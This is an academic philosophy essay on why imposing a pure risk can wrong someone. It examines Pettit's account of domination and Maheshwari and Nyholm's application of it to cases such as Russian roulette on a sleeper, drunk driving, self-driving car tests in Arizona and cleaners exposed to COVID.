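# Domination and subjection to others' power as the wrong in imposing risk

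## The complaint that remains when a risked harm never happens

The ethics of risk asks when people may put one another in danger, and why it is wrong when they may not. The wrong is often easier to identify when someone is injured. If a factory lets solvent seep into a village's wells and people fall ill, the villagers can point to the illness. If the solvent drains away and everyone stays healthy, many people think the villagers still have a complaint, but it is less clear what the complaint is. Some philosophers think it is about power, because the factory's owners decided whether the villagers would be in danger and did not have to answer to them for it. This idea draws on the work of Philip Pettit and Arthur Ripstein. Pettit, a political theorist, defines domination as subjection to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Ripstein, a philosopher of law, argues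 that a trespasser can wrong an owner even if he leaves everything as he found it.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) calls two cases the stock examples in this discussion. In one, a friend comes into your room while you sleep and plays Russian roulette on you for his own amusement. The revolver has one bullet in it. He pulls the trigger, nothing happens, and you never find out. In the other, a drunk driver speeds past while you are driving carefully. He endangers everyone on the road but hits no one.

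The careful driver may have been frightened, but the sleeper noticed nothing. Still, almost everyone thinks the friend's act was worse than inadvisable. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, lists signs that the friend infringed the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure, his own or anyone else's, could justify the act. The sleeper or a bystander could legitimately have used force, even extreme force, to stop him. Punishing him would also be legitimate unless he had a strong reason or an excuse. Smith treats these signs as defeasible evidence, which seems right. They show that the act was seriously wrong and probably wronged the sleeper, but they don't show what the sleeper's complaint is about.

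### Risk, harm and wrong

To impose a risk on someone is to create or raise the probability that something bad happens to them. This includes even making toast, Smith's example, which could start a fire that kills the neighbour, though he puts the chance at one in billions. So an act is not wrong merely because it imposes a risk.

A pure risk is an imposed risk that never results in the harm risked, as when the drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. The term comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay *Imposing Risks*, which appeared in a 1983 collection, according to MIT's list of her publications. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, reserves the term for cases where the potential victim is also unaware of the risk and has no beliefs about it. Under this narrower definition, the sleeper faces a pure risk but the frightened driver does not. Under the wider one, which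 Maheshwari and Nyholm use, both do.

Harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wronging someone means treating them in a way that gives them a complaint, whether or not they end up worse off. Either can happen without the other. A woman who breaks an attacker's arm to save her life harms him, but he has no complaint against her. *In defense of no one* (Bowen 2025) uses permissible self-defence as the ordinary example of harming without wronging. A man who reads his sister's diary, puts it back and never thinks of it again may leave her no worse off, but most people would say he wronged her.

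A pro tanto wrong is wrong in one respect, so it needs a justification, and sometimes there is one. Smith discusses a case in which you suddenly fall ill and the only drug that can save you is in someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask. You are permitted to take it, even though you knowingly infringe the owner's right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* contrasts killing one innocent person to save two strangers, which is presumably impermissible, with killing one to save a billion, which is presumably permissible. The right to life is the same in both cases, but the reasons for infringing it are stronger in the second. Similarly, the claim that people have a complaint about the risks others impose on them does not by itself imply that anyone must stop imposing those risks.

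### What the sleeper did not lose

The most obvious way to explain the sleeper's complaint is to find something he lost.

Distress cannot explain the sleeper's complaint, since he felt none. A review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, makes the general point in discussing the legal philosopher John Oberdiek that if risking is wrong in itself, knock-on effects such as the victim's distress cannot be what makes it wrong. If the sleeper found out a week later and bought a lock, he would have a further complaint about the lock and the bad nights, but it seems odd to think he had no complaint until then.

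Perhaps the friend set back one of the sleeper's interests or frustrated one of his preferences. People do prefer not to be at risk of being shot, but mostly because they prefer not to be shot, and nobody shot the sleeper. Similarly, someone who wants a low chance of rain only for the sake of a picnic loses nothing from a high chance if the day stays dry. A defender can reply that security is worth having for its own sake, so a night spent in danger is worse even if the sleeper cannot tell. This position is respectable, but it has an awkward consequence when the risked harm does happen. Suppose two people receive identical wounds, one after a one-in-six chance of being shot and the other after a three-in-six chance. If risk is itself a harm that grows with the odds, the second person has been harmed more, which is hard to believe when their wounds are the same.

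The remaining candidate is the victim's range of safe choices. One version compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path, which leaves the path in place but means nobody can safely take it. This fits the drunk driver well, since nobody near him could drive home safely while he was on the road. It fits the sleeper less well. He was not choosing anything at the time, and when he woke up he had every option he had gone to bed with. One could insist that sleeping safely was an option and that his friend spoiled it, so that he lost one safe night he believed he had. That is true, but it seems an inadequate description of his friend pointing a loaded gun at his head.

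None of this refutes the accounts based on welfare or options, which may well explain part of what is wrong in many cases. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, object to both, calling them the Harm Account and the Autonomy Account. They start from the idea that people commit wrongs "when they cast the dice", whatever the outcome. The sleeper's case illustrates this clearly because it involves so little loss that could explain the wrong.

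A much simpler explanation needs no loss at all. Playing Russian roulette on the sleeper was wrong because it could have killed him. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, defends a version of this answer, on which risking an act is wrong, other things being equal, because the act risked is wrong. She contrasts it with the many theories that look for some separate feature of risking, such as harm, lost freedom or domination. Her approach fits how people ordinarily talk. It also explains why risking someone's life is worse than risking their ankle, since killing is worse than breaking an ankle.

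Anyone who appeals to power to explain the complaint therefore has to show that power adds something. Suppose two towns lie below identical dams, with the same chance of a flood and the same number of people at risk. In one town, the residents can hold the operator to account and have the water level lowered. In the other, the operator sets the level as he likes and happens to choose the same one. Neither dam bursts, but the people of the second town seem to have a grievance that the people of the first do not. Readers who see no difference will probably be content with the simpler explanation, but those who do have a reason to look at the relation between the people who impose a risk and the people who bear it.

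### The argument from power

The relational alternative, put as briefly as possible, goes like this:

1. Someone else settled whether you would be in danger.
2. You had no control over that decision, and they did not have to answer to you for it.
3. Being subject to such power is itself a ground of complaint.
4. So your complaint does not wait for the outcome.

On this argument, the revolver's empty chamber doesn't affect the sleeper's complaint, because everything the sleeper has to complain about has already happened by the time the hammer falls. The same is true of the careful driver. The drunk driver had taken the careful driver's life in his hands, to use a phrase Maheshwari and Nyholm take from the philosopher Rahul Kumar.

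Each of these arguments can be challenged. It may be wrong to say that someone else settled whether you would be in danger, since the friend chose whether to pull the trigger but not where the bullet was. It is also unclear whether raising a probability interferes with a person's choices when each choice is still available and will very likely turn out fine. And where many people contribute to one danger, as when the exhaust of ten thousand cars pollutes a town's air, perhaps no single one of them settled anything.

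The line about control and answerability leaves open how much of either would be enough. Russian roulette and drunk driving are crimes nearly everywhere, so the friend and the drunk driver in the stock cases are legally answerable for what they did. They escape because nobody catches them. Maheshwari and Nyholm count power as dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and they allow that both conditions come in degrees. On their view, a law against Russian roulette could reduce the friend's power without removing it. But that doesn't settle whether the sleeper would need a veto, a vote, a reliable police force or a right to sue before his complaint went away.

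The argument depends mostly on the third line, the claim that subjection to such power is itself a ground of complaint. An obvious worry is that this gives too many people a complaint. Anyone standing behind you on a railway platform could push you off it, and any driver coming the other way could swerve into you. If the mere ability to endanger someone gives them a complaint, then everybody has one against everybody. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that in everyday cases the complaint is only pro tanto, and that the benefits of driving, for example, outweigh it. Whether that reply is enough depends on how small a complaint can get before it stops being one. A rival diagnosis is that people are offended by being ranked as inferiors whose safety counts for less. On that view, power matters only where it carries such a ranking, so any complaint that two drunk drivers have when they endanger each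 other as equals would need another basis.

If the complaint is grounded in subjection to another's power, it remains even when the risked harm never happens. Accepting this means accepting that a person can be wronged without suffering any loss. Ripstein's example of the trespasser is supposed to show that this is possible, but the trespasser uses something that belongs to someone else. The drunk driver uses only his own car and the public road, so extending the point to him takes a further argument.

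As it stands, the argument doesn't depend on how bad the risked outcome is. A friend who tosses a coin over whether to kill you and a friend who tosses a coin over whether to hide your shoes have both decided something that affects you without your knowledge. Defenders can say that domination is worse when it affects more important choices, and Maheshwari and Nyholm say something close to this. But then the badness of death is part of the explanation, as we would expect on Maheshwari's simpler account. The two explanations may be better seen as complementary than as competing.

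### Risk as harm, imposition as wrong, power as wrong

Three claims are easy to confuse: that risk is a harm, that imposing risk is a wrong, and that having the power to impose it is a wrong. People who accept one often write as if they had established the others.

The claim that risk is a harm is about how well a person's life goes and has no particular connection with what anybody did. If it is true, a loose roof tile harms the people who walk under it, even if a storm loosened it overnight and no one could have known. Rowe points out that if the claim is false, a risk cannot be bad for someone by being harmful to them, and a number of arguments in the ethics of risk can no longer be used. The argument from power would be just as strong if risk were never a harm.

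The claim that imposing risk is a wrong concerns an act and the person who has a complaint against it. One can accept it without taking any view about harm or mentioning power. Smith sets aside the theory that pure risks are harms, noting that it would change how the puzzles about a right against risk are stated but would not, as far as he can tell, immediately solve them. On Maheshwari's account, the friend's act is wrong because killing is wrong, and it would be wrong however closely the friend was supervised.

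The claim about power is the strangest of the three because it can be true on a night when nothing happens. Suppose the friend keeps his revolver in a drawer by the bed. He could take it out whenever he liked without anyone knowing, but he never does. Nobody has imposed Russian roulette on the sleeper, though the sleeper might fairly say that living with such a man is itself risky. If it is wrong for anyone to hold such power over another person, the sleeper still has a complaint every night of the year, perhaps against the friend, or perhaps against whoever lets the arrangement continue.

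The phrase "even if nothing happens" can mean that someone imposed a risk and the harm never came, or that someone could have imposed the risk and did not. Pettit's theory is primarily about the second case, unused power. If unused power gives people a complaint, then power that somebody used, and that luckily did no damage, seems to give them one too. But this inference doesn't explain why the sleeper surely has more to complain of on the night his friend pulls the trigger than on the nights when the gun stays in the drawer, since the friend has the same power on all of them. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow for the difference by counting a risk imposition as dominating either when it makes one person's safety depend on another or when it is itself an exercise of arbitrary power. They leave fairly open how much the exercise adds, and why.

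## Domination as uncontrolled power over another's choices

Pettit's theory of freedom is meant to explain why the sleeper might object to the friend who keeps a revolver in the drawer, even though the friend never takes it out and does nothing to him. The theory's model of unfreedom is Roman slavery. The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a slave's relation to his master, or *dominus*. They contrasted the slave with the *liber*, the citizen who could make ordinary choices without anyone's permission. Writers who take up this idea are called republicans, after the Roman republic and its later admirers.

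Pettit has been revising the theory for thirty years. His *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) gave an early definition of domination, and his book *Republicanism* (1997) gave the ideal its usual name, freedom as non-domination. *On the People's Terms* (2012) applied it to the state. His most recent statement of the theory, *Domination and Subordination* (2026), replies to the political philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the underlying grievance is about inferior standing. Most of the theory has stayed the same, but some of the changes matter for risk.

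### Options and interference

Pettit defines a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. For example, someone with a grievance about a new tax might write to a newspaper, ring a radio station or keep quiet. Options are distinct when they differ in a way that matters to the chooser or that people conventionally treat as mattering, so writing a letter and sending an email don't normally count as two options.

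Another agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A censor who shuts a newspaper removes the option of writing to it. An employer who docks a day's pay for every letter an employee writes to the newspaper replaces that option with writing and losing a day's pay. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls the replacement "X-minus" and counts it as a new option for anyone who minds the penalty. An editor who falsely tells people that he no longer prints letters misrepresents the option. Offering a reward that the person can refuse is not interference, because the original option is still there.

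Interference in this sense need not be wrong. In the 1996 article (also published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder*, 2010), Pettit gives the example of deliberately occupying the only phone box so that someone else can't make a call. The person in the phone box interferes, though he may be within his rights. A pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine also interferes, even though he only declines to act. But in 1996 Pettit required interference to be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation, so nobody could interfere by accident. The 2026 paper doesn't repeat that wording, though in a footnote Pettit distances himself from philosophers who think people can interfere unknowingly.

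### Raising the probability of a cost

In the 2026 paper, Pettit writes that one way to replace an option is to make it more likely that anyone who chooses it will suffer something they mind about. He has in mind mainly costs and penalties. This is the most important point for risk, because it means that interference can be complete before anyone suffers a penalty, and even if no one ever does.

Suppose a nurse can get to work by bus or by walking over a hill. The farmer who owns the hill starts shooting a rifle across the footpath every morning for practice. The path is still open, but walking it now carries, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shot. Since she minds that risk, the walk is a different option from the one she had before, and the farmer has interfered with her choice even if he never hits her. He has interfered even if she always takes the bus, because Pettit counts interference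 with any option, not only the one a person prefers. If he also tells her that he shoots only on Sundays, he interferes twice, by replacing the walk and by misrepresenting it.

This is close to the idea that imposing a risk is like laying a trap on a path. The nurse can complain that she has lost a safe walk. Pettit's main addition is that she can also complain about the farmer's power to decide whether she has one. If he puts the rifle away out of kindness, she can walk safely again, but only for as long as he feels kind.

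Some dangers don't fit this pattern. Suppose the farmer gives up shooting and stores old explosives in his barn, where an explosion at any hour would flatten the whole village. The nurse is in the same danger whether she walks or takes the bus, and whether she writes to the newspaper or keeps quiet. Taken literally, then, Pettit's wording doesn't cover what the farmer has done. It seems a stretch to say that he has replaced all her options with slightly worse versions, since none of them has become worse compared with the others.

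A better reply is that the farmer affects a wider choice. The nurse also chooses where to live, and living in the village now carries a danger that living elsewhere does not. Moving house is one of Pettit's own examples of an important choice, so the farmer does interfere with something that matters. The same reply works for dams and factories. It gets weaker as the danger spreads, and it would fail if the danger covered the whole planet, because nowhere would be safer.

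Pettit's 2012 book distinguishes specific obstacles from general ones, which helps a little here. The philosopher Thomas Simpson describes the distinction in his critique of Pettit, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). A specific obstacle, such as a roadblock, stops someone from driving to the city centre, while a general obstacle, such as a fuel shortage, stops them from driving anywhere. On Simpson's reading, both can be interference, but Pettit is mostly concerned with specific obstacles, which he calls invasions. The explosives are more like the fuel shortage, because they threaten the nurse's capacity to choose anything at all. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit treats that capacity as something a person needs before the question of who controls her choices can arise.

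The difficulty has a limited effect, because domination requires only the power to interfere. If the farmer could blow up the village whenever he liked, he could remove every option the villagers have, and that would be interference on any reading. Keeping the explosives there is hard to classify, because it makes everyone less safe without making any everyday choice riskier than the alternatives.

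### The slave with a kindly master

A person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. In the 2026 paper, Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets her speak as she wishes, but she depends on his continuing to allow it.

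The best-known example is the slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, calls this the case of the lucky slave. Pettit uses it against the view, associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that freedom is the absence of interference. That view implies that the lucky slave is free while his luck holds. But he is still a slave, and Pettit thinks the view leaves out the master's power. The slave acts as he does only because the master is content to let him. Berlin had compared options to doors that must all be open for a person to be free, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

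A defender of Berlin can reply that kind masters sometimes turn cruel, so perhaps the slave is unfree simply because interference is likely, and becomes freer as it becomes less likely. Pettit's answer resembles Berlin's own argument that if being free meant only that nothing blocked what you preferred to do, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit thinks it just as absurd that a slave could free himself by flattery. In a line that Simpson quotes, he denies that anyone can become free by "cozying up to the powerful". The political theorist Cécile Laborde similarly objects in *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) that, on the probability view, slaves could become free merely by making their masters less likely to interfere. A slave who did this would be better off, but it is hard to believe that he would be any less a slave.

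This is a strong argument against the view that only probability matters, but it is weaker evidence that power is what matters, because slavery is wrong in so many ways. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery and caste "heavily overdetermined". The law treats even a lucky slave as property, and his society ranks him below everyone else. Someone who feels sure that the slave is unfree may be responding to either of those facts. Modern parallels, such as the employer or the husband whose culture gives him powers that his wife lacks, are therefore a better test.

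Pettit has become stricter about how far a powerful person's goodwill can reduce domination. In 1996 he allowed that a powerful person dominates others a little less if he accepts a code of honour and lets them rebuke him for breaking it, but not if he merely has harmless inclinations. By 2012, on Simpson's account, Pettit held that even sincere moral conviction was not enough, since people sometimes act against their convictions, and that only an external check would do. Simpson illustrates this with a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and tells her to return it only a day after he asks for it. When she makes him wait, she interferes on his terms and doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she made him wait because she had decided it was good for him. Similarly, a farmer who conscientiously checks that the path is clear before shooting makes the nurse safer, but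 he still decides whether to check.

### At will and with impunity

Domination must take more than the ability to interfere, since nearly everyone can interfere with somebody. In 1996 Pettit required a capacity to interfere with impunity and at will in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make. The capacity must also be ready for use, which Pettit illustrates with a joke about a man who, asked whether he plays the piano, says he doesn't know because he has never tried. Strangers who could overpower you if they organised themselves likewise lack a ready capacity, and Pettit calls their domination merely virtual. In 2026 he distinguishes what is possible for an existing agent from the mere possibility of such an agent emerging.

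Someone interferes with impunity if the victim can't fight back, no authority will punish the interference and he owes nobody a justification. He interferes at will if he can start whenever he likes, without waiting for an independent condition that would legitimate it. Few people have either power in full. Pettit's examples include a husband who can beat his wife and expect only mild disapproval from the neighbours, and a jailer who hardly bothers to hide his cruelty. Domination therefore comes in degrees. It also varies in scope, since an employer may dominate a worker in the office and have no power over her at home.

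Republicans traditionally call this kind of power arbitrary, which is misleading because an arbitrary decision usually means an unreasonable one. Pettit means only that nobody checks the power. In 2026 he separates an arbitrary power of interference, which he objects to, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to interfere for bad reasons. Simpson notes that Pettit's 2012 book replaces "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". A dam operator may choose the same water level a panel of engineers would have chosen, but his power is still arbitrary if nobody could have made him choose it. A judge who passes a harsh sentence interferes much more severely, yet she need not dominate the prisoner if the law fixes when she may impose it and a higher court can overturn it. Showing that a risk was reasonable therefore doesn't answer the complaint about domination, though it may answer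 others.

Republicans disagree about whether a momentary advantage is enough for domination. Pettit thinks a mugger who seizes an opportunity dominates his victim. Laborde disagrees, because she defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will", meaning roughly one that laws and social norms support. A slaveholder can expect help from other masters and the courts, but a mugger in a society with effective laws can't expect such help. On her definition, the friend playing Russian roulette and the drunk driver are more like the mugger than the slaveholder, so the people they endanger would have to object on other grounds. A factory owner whose regulators always ignore his violations fits her definition much better.

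### Basic liberties

Plenty of uncontrolled power is trivial. A flatmate who could hide your shoes, for example, has some power over what you wear. Pettit allows that domination of any choice may be pro tanto bad, but he thinks it is clearly objectionable only when it amounts to dominating a person. That requires power over someone's basic liberties, the choices important for flourishing in their society. His examples include managing your own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house and entering contracts, though the list would have been different in ancient Rome.

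Everyone must be able to exercise the basic liberties at the same time. As Pettit points out in the 2024 chapter, nobody can have the liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like, but the rules of the road define a liberty to travel that everyone can use together. The choices must also keep their appeal when many people make them. Speaking to an audience whenever you wish would not be worth much if everyone else were doing it too. Law and custom therefore have to define the liberties as well as protect them. Presumably these rules would not include a liberty to drive drunk, so the drunk driver can't defend his conduct as the exercise of a basic liberty.

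Pettit rejects measuring a person's freedom by adding up their undominated choices, partly because power over a choice is hard to measure. It varies with how long the power lasts, what its holder could do with it and how much he would lose by using it. He also thinks that republicans traditionally saw freedom as a status that citizens share equally. According to the publisher's description of *On the People's Terms*, people are free to the extent that they all have security in the same fundamental choices on the same public basis.

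Basic liberties also explain why the stakes matter. A friend who tosses a coin over the sleeper's life, and not just his shoes, has power over every choice the sleeper will ever make. Pettit's theory accounts for physical safety indirectly, through the choices that a dead or injured person can no longer make. Some readers will think this explanation is backwards, because the sleeper presumably minds being killed more than losing his freedom of association.

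### The eyeball test

Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge whether people have enough security in their basic liberties. They do when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. A timid man who trembles before a harmless neighbour passes because he has no good reason for fear, while a slave who defiantly stares down his master fails because he does have one. Someone who defers to a rich aunt because he wants her affection may also pass, since his reason for deferring isn't her power to interfere. Laborde notes that failing the test is a symptom of domination, not what domination consists in.

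A person can pass the test without absolute protection. Pettit says that people may not need protection from interference that imposes only trivial penalties. Social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain a powerful neighbour from more serious interference, even where the law doesn't. In the 2024 chapter he adds that free persons may differ in how much crime they suffer, provided they stand to benefit equally from the system that protects them. So meeting a drunk driver doesn't show that the careful driver lacks the status of a free person, since she may have been unlucky under a system that protects her as well as anyone.

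We can't use the test to work out what probability of harm is acceptable. The villagers whose wells are near the solvent tanks may have good reason to fear the solvent, but the test is whether they have reason to fear the owners. Suppose one of them hesitates to criticise the company at a public meeting because the owners decide how soon to repair the tanks on her side of the village. She has a reason to defer to them even if a leak is very unlikely. In another village the tanks are older and a leak is more likely, but the residents can get an inspector to order repairs, so they may have no reason to defer to anyone. Someone might still sensibly prefer to live in the first village, because a leak is less likely there.

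### Who has to know about the power

Domination can exist without anyone feeling afraid. Pettit says that a person who learns afterwards that she was under someone's power for a time will recognise that she was not fully free then. In 1996 he expected most domination to be common knowledge, because people have a strong interest in knowing who has power over them, and the sources of power, such as money or physical strength, are usually visible. He made an exception for hidden manipulation. Many risks resemble this exception because the people exposed can't see them, as when solvent gets into villagers' groundwater.

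This half of the awareness condition fits the sleeper's case well. His friend knows that he is holding a gun to the sleeper's head and could remove every option the sleeper would have in the morning. The friend's power extends to the choices the sleeper will have when he wakes, so it doesn't matter much that he isn't choosing anything at the time. If the sleeper finds out years later, he learns that he was in his friend's power that night.

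To dominate someone, a person must know that they have the power to interfere. In 2026 Pettit writes that someone unaware of having the resources to interfere has "a material power of interfering but not a power of interference, period". The person need not know that the power is objectionable. One of Pettit's examples from 1996 is Torvald Helmer, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who knows that he controls his wife and dominates her even though he thinks his control is good for her.

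Suppose a woman's boiler is leaking carbon monoxide into the flat upstairs without her knowing. Her neighbour may be in more danger than the sleeper was. She could end the danger by turning off the boiler, but she doesn't dominate him, because she doesn't know that it gives her any power over him. If he has a complaint, it must be about something else, such as her failure to get the boiler serviced. He might also complain about the state, since Pettit thinks people can address a complaint to someone who could put a problem right even if they didn't cause it. Once an engineer tells her about the leak, she can knowingly leave the boiler on or turn it off, so she gains a power over her neighbour even though the danger to him hasn't changed.

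This need not reward people for not finding things out, because knowing that you have a power is different from knowing how large a risk you are imposing. The owners of a company that never tests its tanks still know that they control the tanks and that solvent is poisonous, so they know they could poison the wells. They can dominate the village on that basis, even if they have avoided learning whether the tanks leak.

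The drunk driver is a harder case. In 1996 Pettit said that an agent has a merely virtual capacity if all that stops him from being able to interfere is that he hasn't recognised a potential victim. The driver knows that his car can kill people and that others are on the road, but he hasn't noticed the careful driver around the next bend. If he has to recognise her in particular, he doesn't dominate her until he sees her headlights, but if he only has to know that somebody will be there, he can dominate whoever it turns out to be. Pettit's remark is compatible with both readings, and his usual examples don't help to decide between them, because masters and employers know whom they have power over. People who impose risks often don't, so explaining the wrong of imposing risk by domination seems to require the looser reading. Pettit gives that reading some support in the 2026 paper, where he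 includes the power to act with negligent indifference to other people's interests among the asymmetries that can give rise to domination.

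## Risk imposition as an exercise of dominating power

Most of Pettit's examples are about masters, husbands and employers, who have power over particular people for years. Maheshwari and Nyholm apply his theory to people who put others in danger. They start from two cases that the *New York Times* reported, whereas philosophers of risk have mostly discussed the sleeper and the careful driver.

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. Others threw rocks or waved guns at the cars. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka. O'Polka said he had heard that the cars needed real-world experience, "but I do not want to be their real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to take part in the test.

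In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained that their contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that infected people had used them. Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its tech and finance staff. Ms Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, said she would not have gone in for her shift if she had known. She asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" and was afraid that she had infected her husband, who was already ill.

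The O'Polkas and Ms Carrion were lucky that no car hit the boy and that she didn't catch the virus. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family and Ms Carrion have a complaint anyway, and try to work out what it is from what these people said. Mr O'Polka and his wife objected that the company had exposed them to a danger they never agreed to. The cleaners objected that people with money and power cared less about their safety than about other people's.

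But both cases involve other wrongs. The contractors concealed a danger from people who needed to know about it, which would be wrong even between equals. So these cases, like slavery, may seem wrong for reasons other than domination.

### What four earlier accounts say about control

In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) examined the popular view that imposing a pure risk is wrong because risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari's later paper with Nyholm concentrates on four accounts that explain the wrong at least partly by how one person treats another, apart from any effect on the victim's welfare. They think each account is partly right about control but doesn't fully explain why control matters.

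Aaron James thinks people have a basic interest in avoiding risk in certain areas of their lives, especially when they can't control their own exposure. Others can respect this interest by giving them a suitable opportunity to control their exposure. The sleeper would have had that opportunity if his friend had left him free to decide whether to put the gun to his own head. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this describes only the control the sleeper lacks and leaves out the friend, who has that control.

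Rahul Kumar's remark that the drunk driver takes the careful driver's life in his hands is at least about the driver. But Kumar is a contractualist, which means roughly that he explains wrongs by the principles people could reasonably agree to live by. On his account, the drunk driver disregards the careful driver's legitimate expectation that other drivers will keep the risk within acceptable limits. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that taking a life in one's hands plays no part in this explanation, so Kumar notices the drunk driver's control over the other's life but does not explain what is wrong with it.

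John Oberdiek thinks that people who impose a risk on someone claim authority they aren't entitled to over that person's life, and in particular over the options that make up that person's autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Maheshwari and Nyholm like his emphasis on authority, but they object that he describes people who merely presume to have a power, whereas Ms Carrion's employers really had it.

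In *Risk imposition and freedom*, Ferretti (2016) argues that imposing a risk diminishes a person's overall freedom, meaning the range of actions that nothing impedes. Her account does not consider authority. Freedom depends on which combinations of actions remain open, so a nurse loses freedom if she can no longer both walk over the hill and arrive safely. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that risks sometimes reduce freedom in this way, but they object that an account concerned only with the options a person actually loses can't explain why it matters who decided that she should lose them.

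The objection to Oberdiek seems too quick. Ms Carrion's employers had the power to send her into a contaminated office, in the sense that she would go if they told her to. It doesn't follow that they had the authority to decide for her how much danger she should face, and Oberdiek's claim is about authority. He could say that they presumed a right they lacked when they used that power. The domination account can still add something, because it explains why such a power is objectionable even when nobody presumes that right.

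*Imposing Risks: A Morally Risky Affair* (Kovner 2018) had already used Pettit's theory to argue that putting people at higher risk can create a morally defective relation with them. That relation might be domination, but it might also be exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. The cleaners' case looks like both, since the contractors could rely on the cleaners to keep turning up because they needed the money.

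### Power difference, dependency and arbitrariness

Maheshwari and Nyholm compare two ways of being at risk from a virus. In one, you are careless, and in the other, your boss alone decides whether to take the precautions that would protect you. The danger may be the same, but you have at least some control over it in the first case, while in the second you are at your boss's mercy. They intend their account to capture this difference. They don't claim that everyone who imposes a risk dominates someone, or that domination is the only wrong when it does occur.

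In Pettit's terms, the O'Polkas and Ms Carrion both suffered interference. The test cars replaced the family's option of walking safely round the neighbourhood with a riskier one, and Ms Carrion's employers misled her about what she was choosing when she went to work. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the interference in both cases was negligent. They thereby drop Pettit's 1996 requirement that interference be intentional, which a theory of risk could hardly keep, because few companies intend to harm anyone.

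They think dominating risk impositions share three features with the standard cases of domination: a difference in power, dependency and arbitrariness. The difference in power is clear in the cleaners' case. Ms Carrion's employers could expose her to the virus, but she couldn't expose them without risking her job.

The harder it would be for someone to leave a relationship, the more dependent they are on it. A swimming coach has to expose learners to some danger, but a learner who can easily find another coach doesn't depend on this one very much. A worker who could easily find another job may likewise depend on her boss too little for him to dominate her. Ms Carrion was in a worse position because she relied for protection on her employers, who had a legal duty to keep her workplace safe but could also take that protection away.

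Great difficulty in leaving is not enough for domination, since people can be stuck with a danger that nobody in particular controls. An essay published by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, argues that flooding in deprived urban areas is a moral issue as well as a technical one, because planning decisions and social conditions impose the risk on the people with the least power to avoid it. They may well be unable to afford to move. But if the danger comes from decades of decisions by different planners and builders, it is hard to say who dominates them. Maheshwari and Nyholm intend their account to apply to risks of this kind, but they develop it for individual adults.

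Maheshwari and Nyholm use "arbitrary" in Pettit's sense. How arbitrary a power is depends partly on how reliable, effective and accessible people's safeguards against it are. They argue that people in Chandler had no control over the tests they were exposed to. Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, which had laxer rules and didn't require some special licences. No law obliged anyone to consult the residents, who would also have struggled to assess or oppose such a technical decision.

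Someone could object that the companies' power was not completely unchecked, because Arizona's elected government was free to forbid the tests. Maheshwari and Nyholm would presumably answer that this check was too remote to help the O'Polkas much, since voting in the next election would do little about a car on their street. The janitors had a more direct channel, which they used when they filed their complaints, but being able to complain after a shift gives workers little control over what happens during it.

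The difference in power fits poorly with the rest of Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, because they also think that equals can dominate each other. When two drunk drivers meet on a road, each puts the other's life at risk. Neither has a higher status or more power, yet on their view each dominates the other. This is puzzling, because they also say that a power relation in which one side often has less power is constitutive of dominating impositions.

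The easiest repair is to say that domination depends on whether you can control the other person's power, and that having as much power as he has doesn't guarantee such control. Two neighbours who could flood each other's cellars may both hold back for fear of retaliation, and then each has some control over the other. The drunk drivers can crash into each other, but this gives neither of them control, because they have no time to deter each other and are too drunk to be deterred. On this reading, a difference in power is a common sign of domination but not part of its definition.

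### Staying on good terms with whoever controls the danger

Maheshwari and Nyholm claim two advantages for their account. The first is that it explains why people object to what might happen next. When Ms Carrion asked who guaranteed her safety, she was asking about future shifts as well as the one she had just worked. Philosophers call republican freedom modally robust because you have it only if you would keep your options in nearby possible worlds where the powerful person changes his mind. Nearby possible worlds are other ways things could easily have gone. Suppose a contractor always happens to warn a cleaner about infected rooms. She is safe as things are, but not in the nearby world where he is in a hurry and doesn't warn her. Laborde describes republican unfreedom as being subjected to a risk of arbitrary interference, so we could say that the cleaner faces a risk that the contractor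 will expose her to the risk of infection.

The account's other advantage is that it draws attention to what people have to do to stay safe. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this ingratiation, by analogy with the slave who becomes servile to avoid provoking a kindly master, and they include burdensome ways of avoiding danger. In an example they take from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, someone afraid of attack may always take taxis or stop going out. Workers carried on in unsafe offices for fear of losing their jobs. The protesters in Chandler risked prison. A risk sometimes stays pure only because the person exposed to it got out of the way, so when we say that nothing happened, we may be ignoring a lot of effort by the victim.

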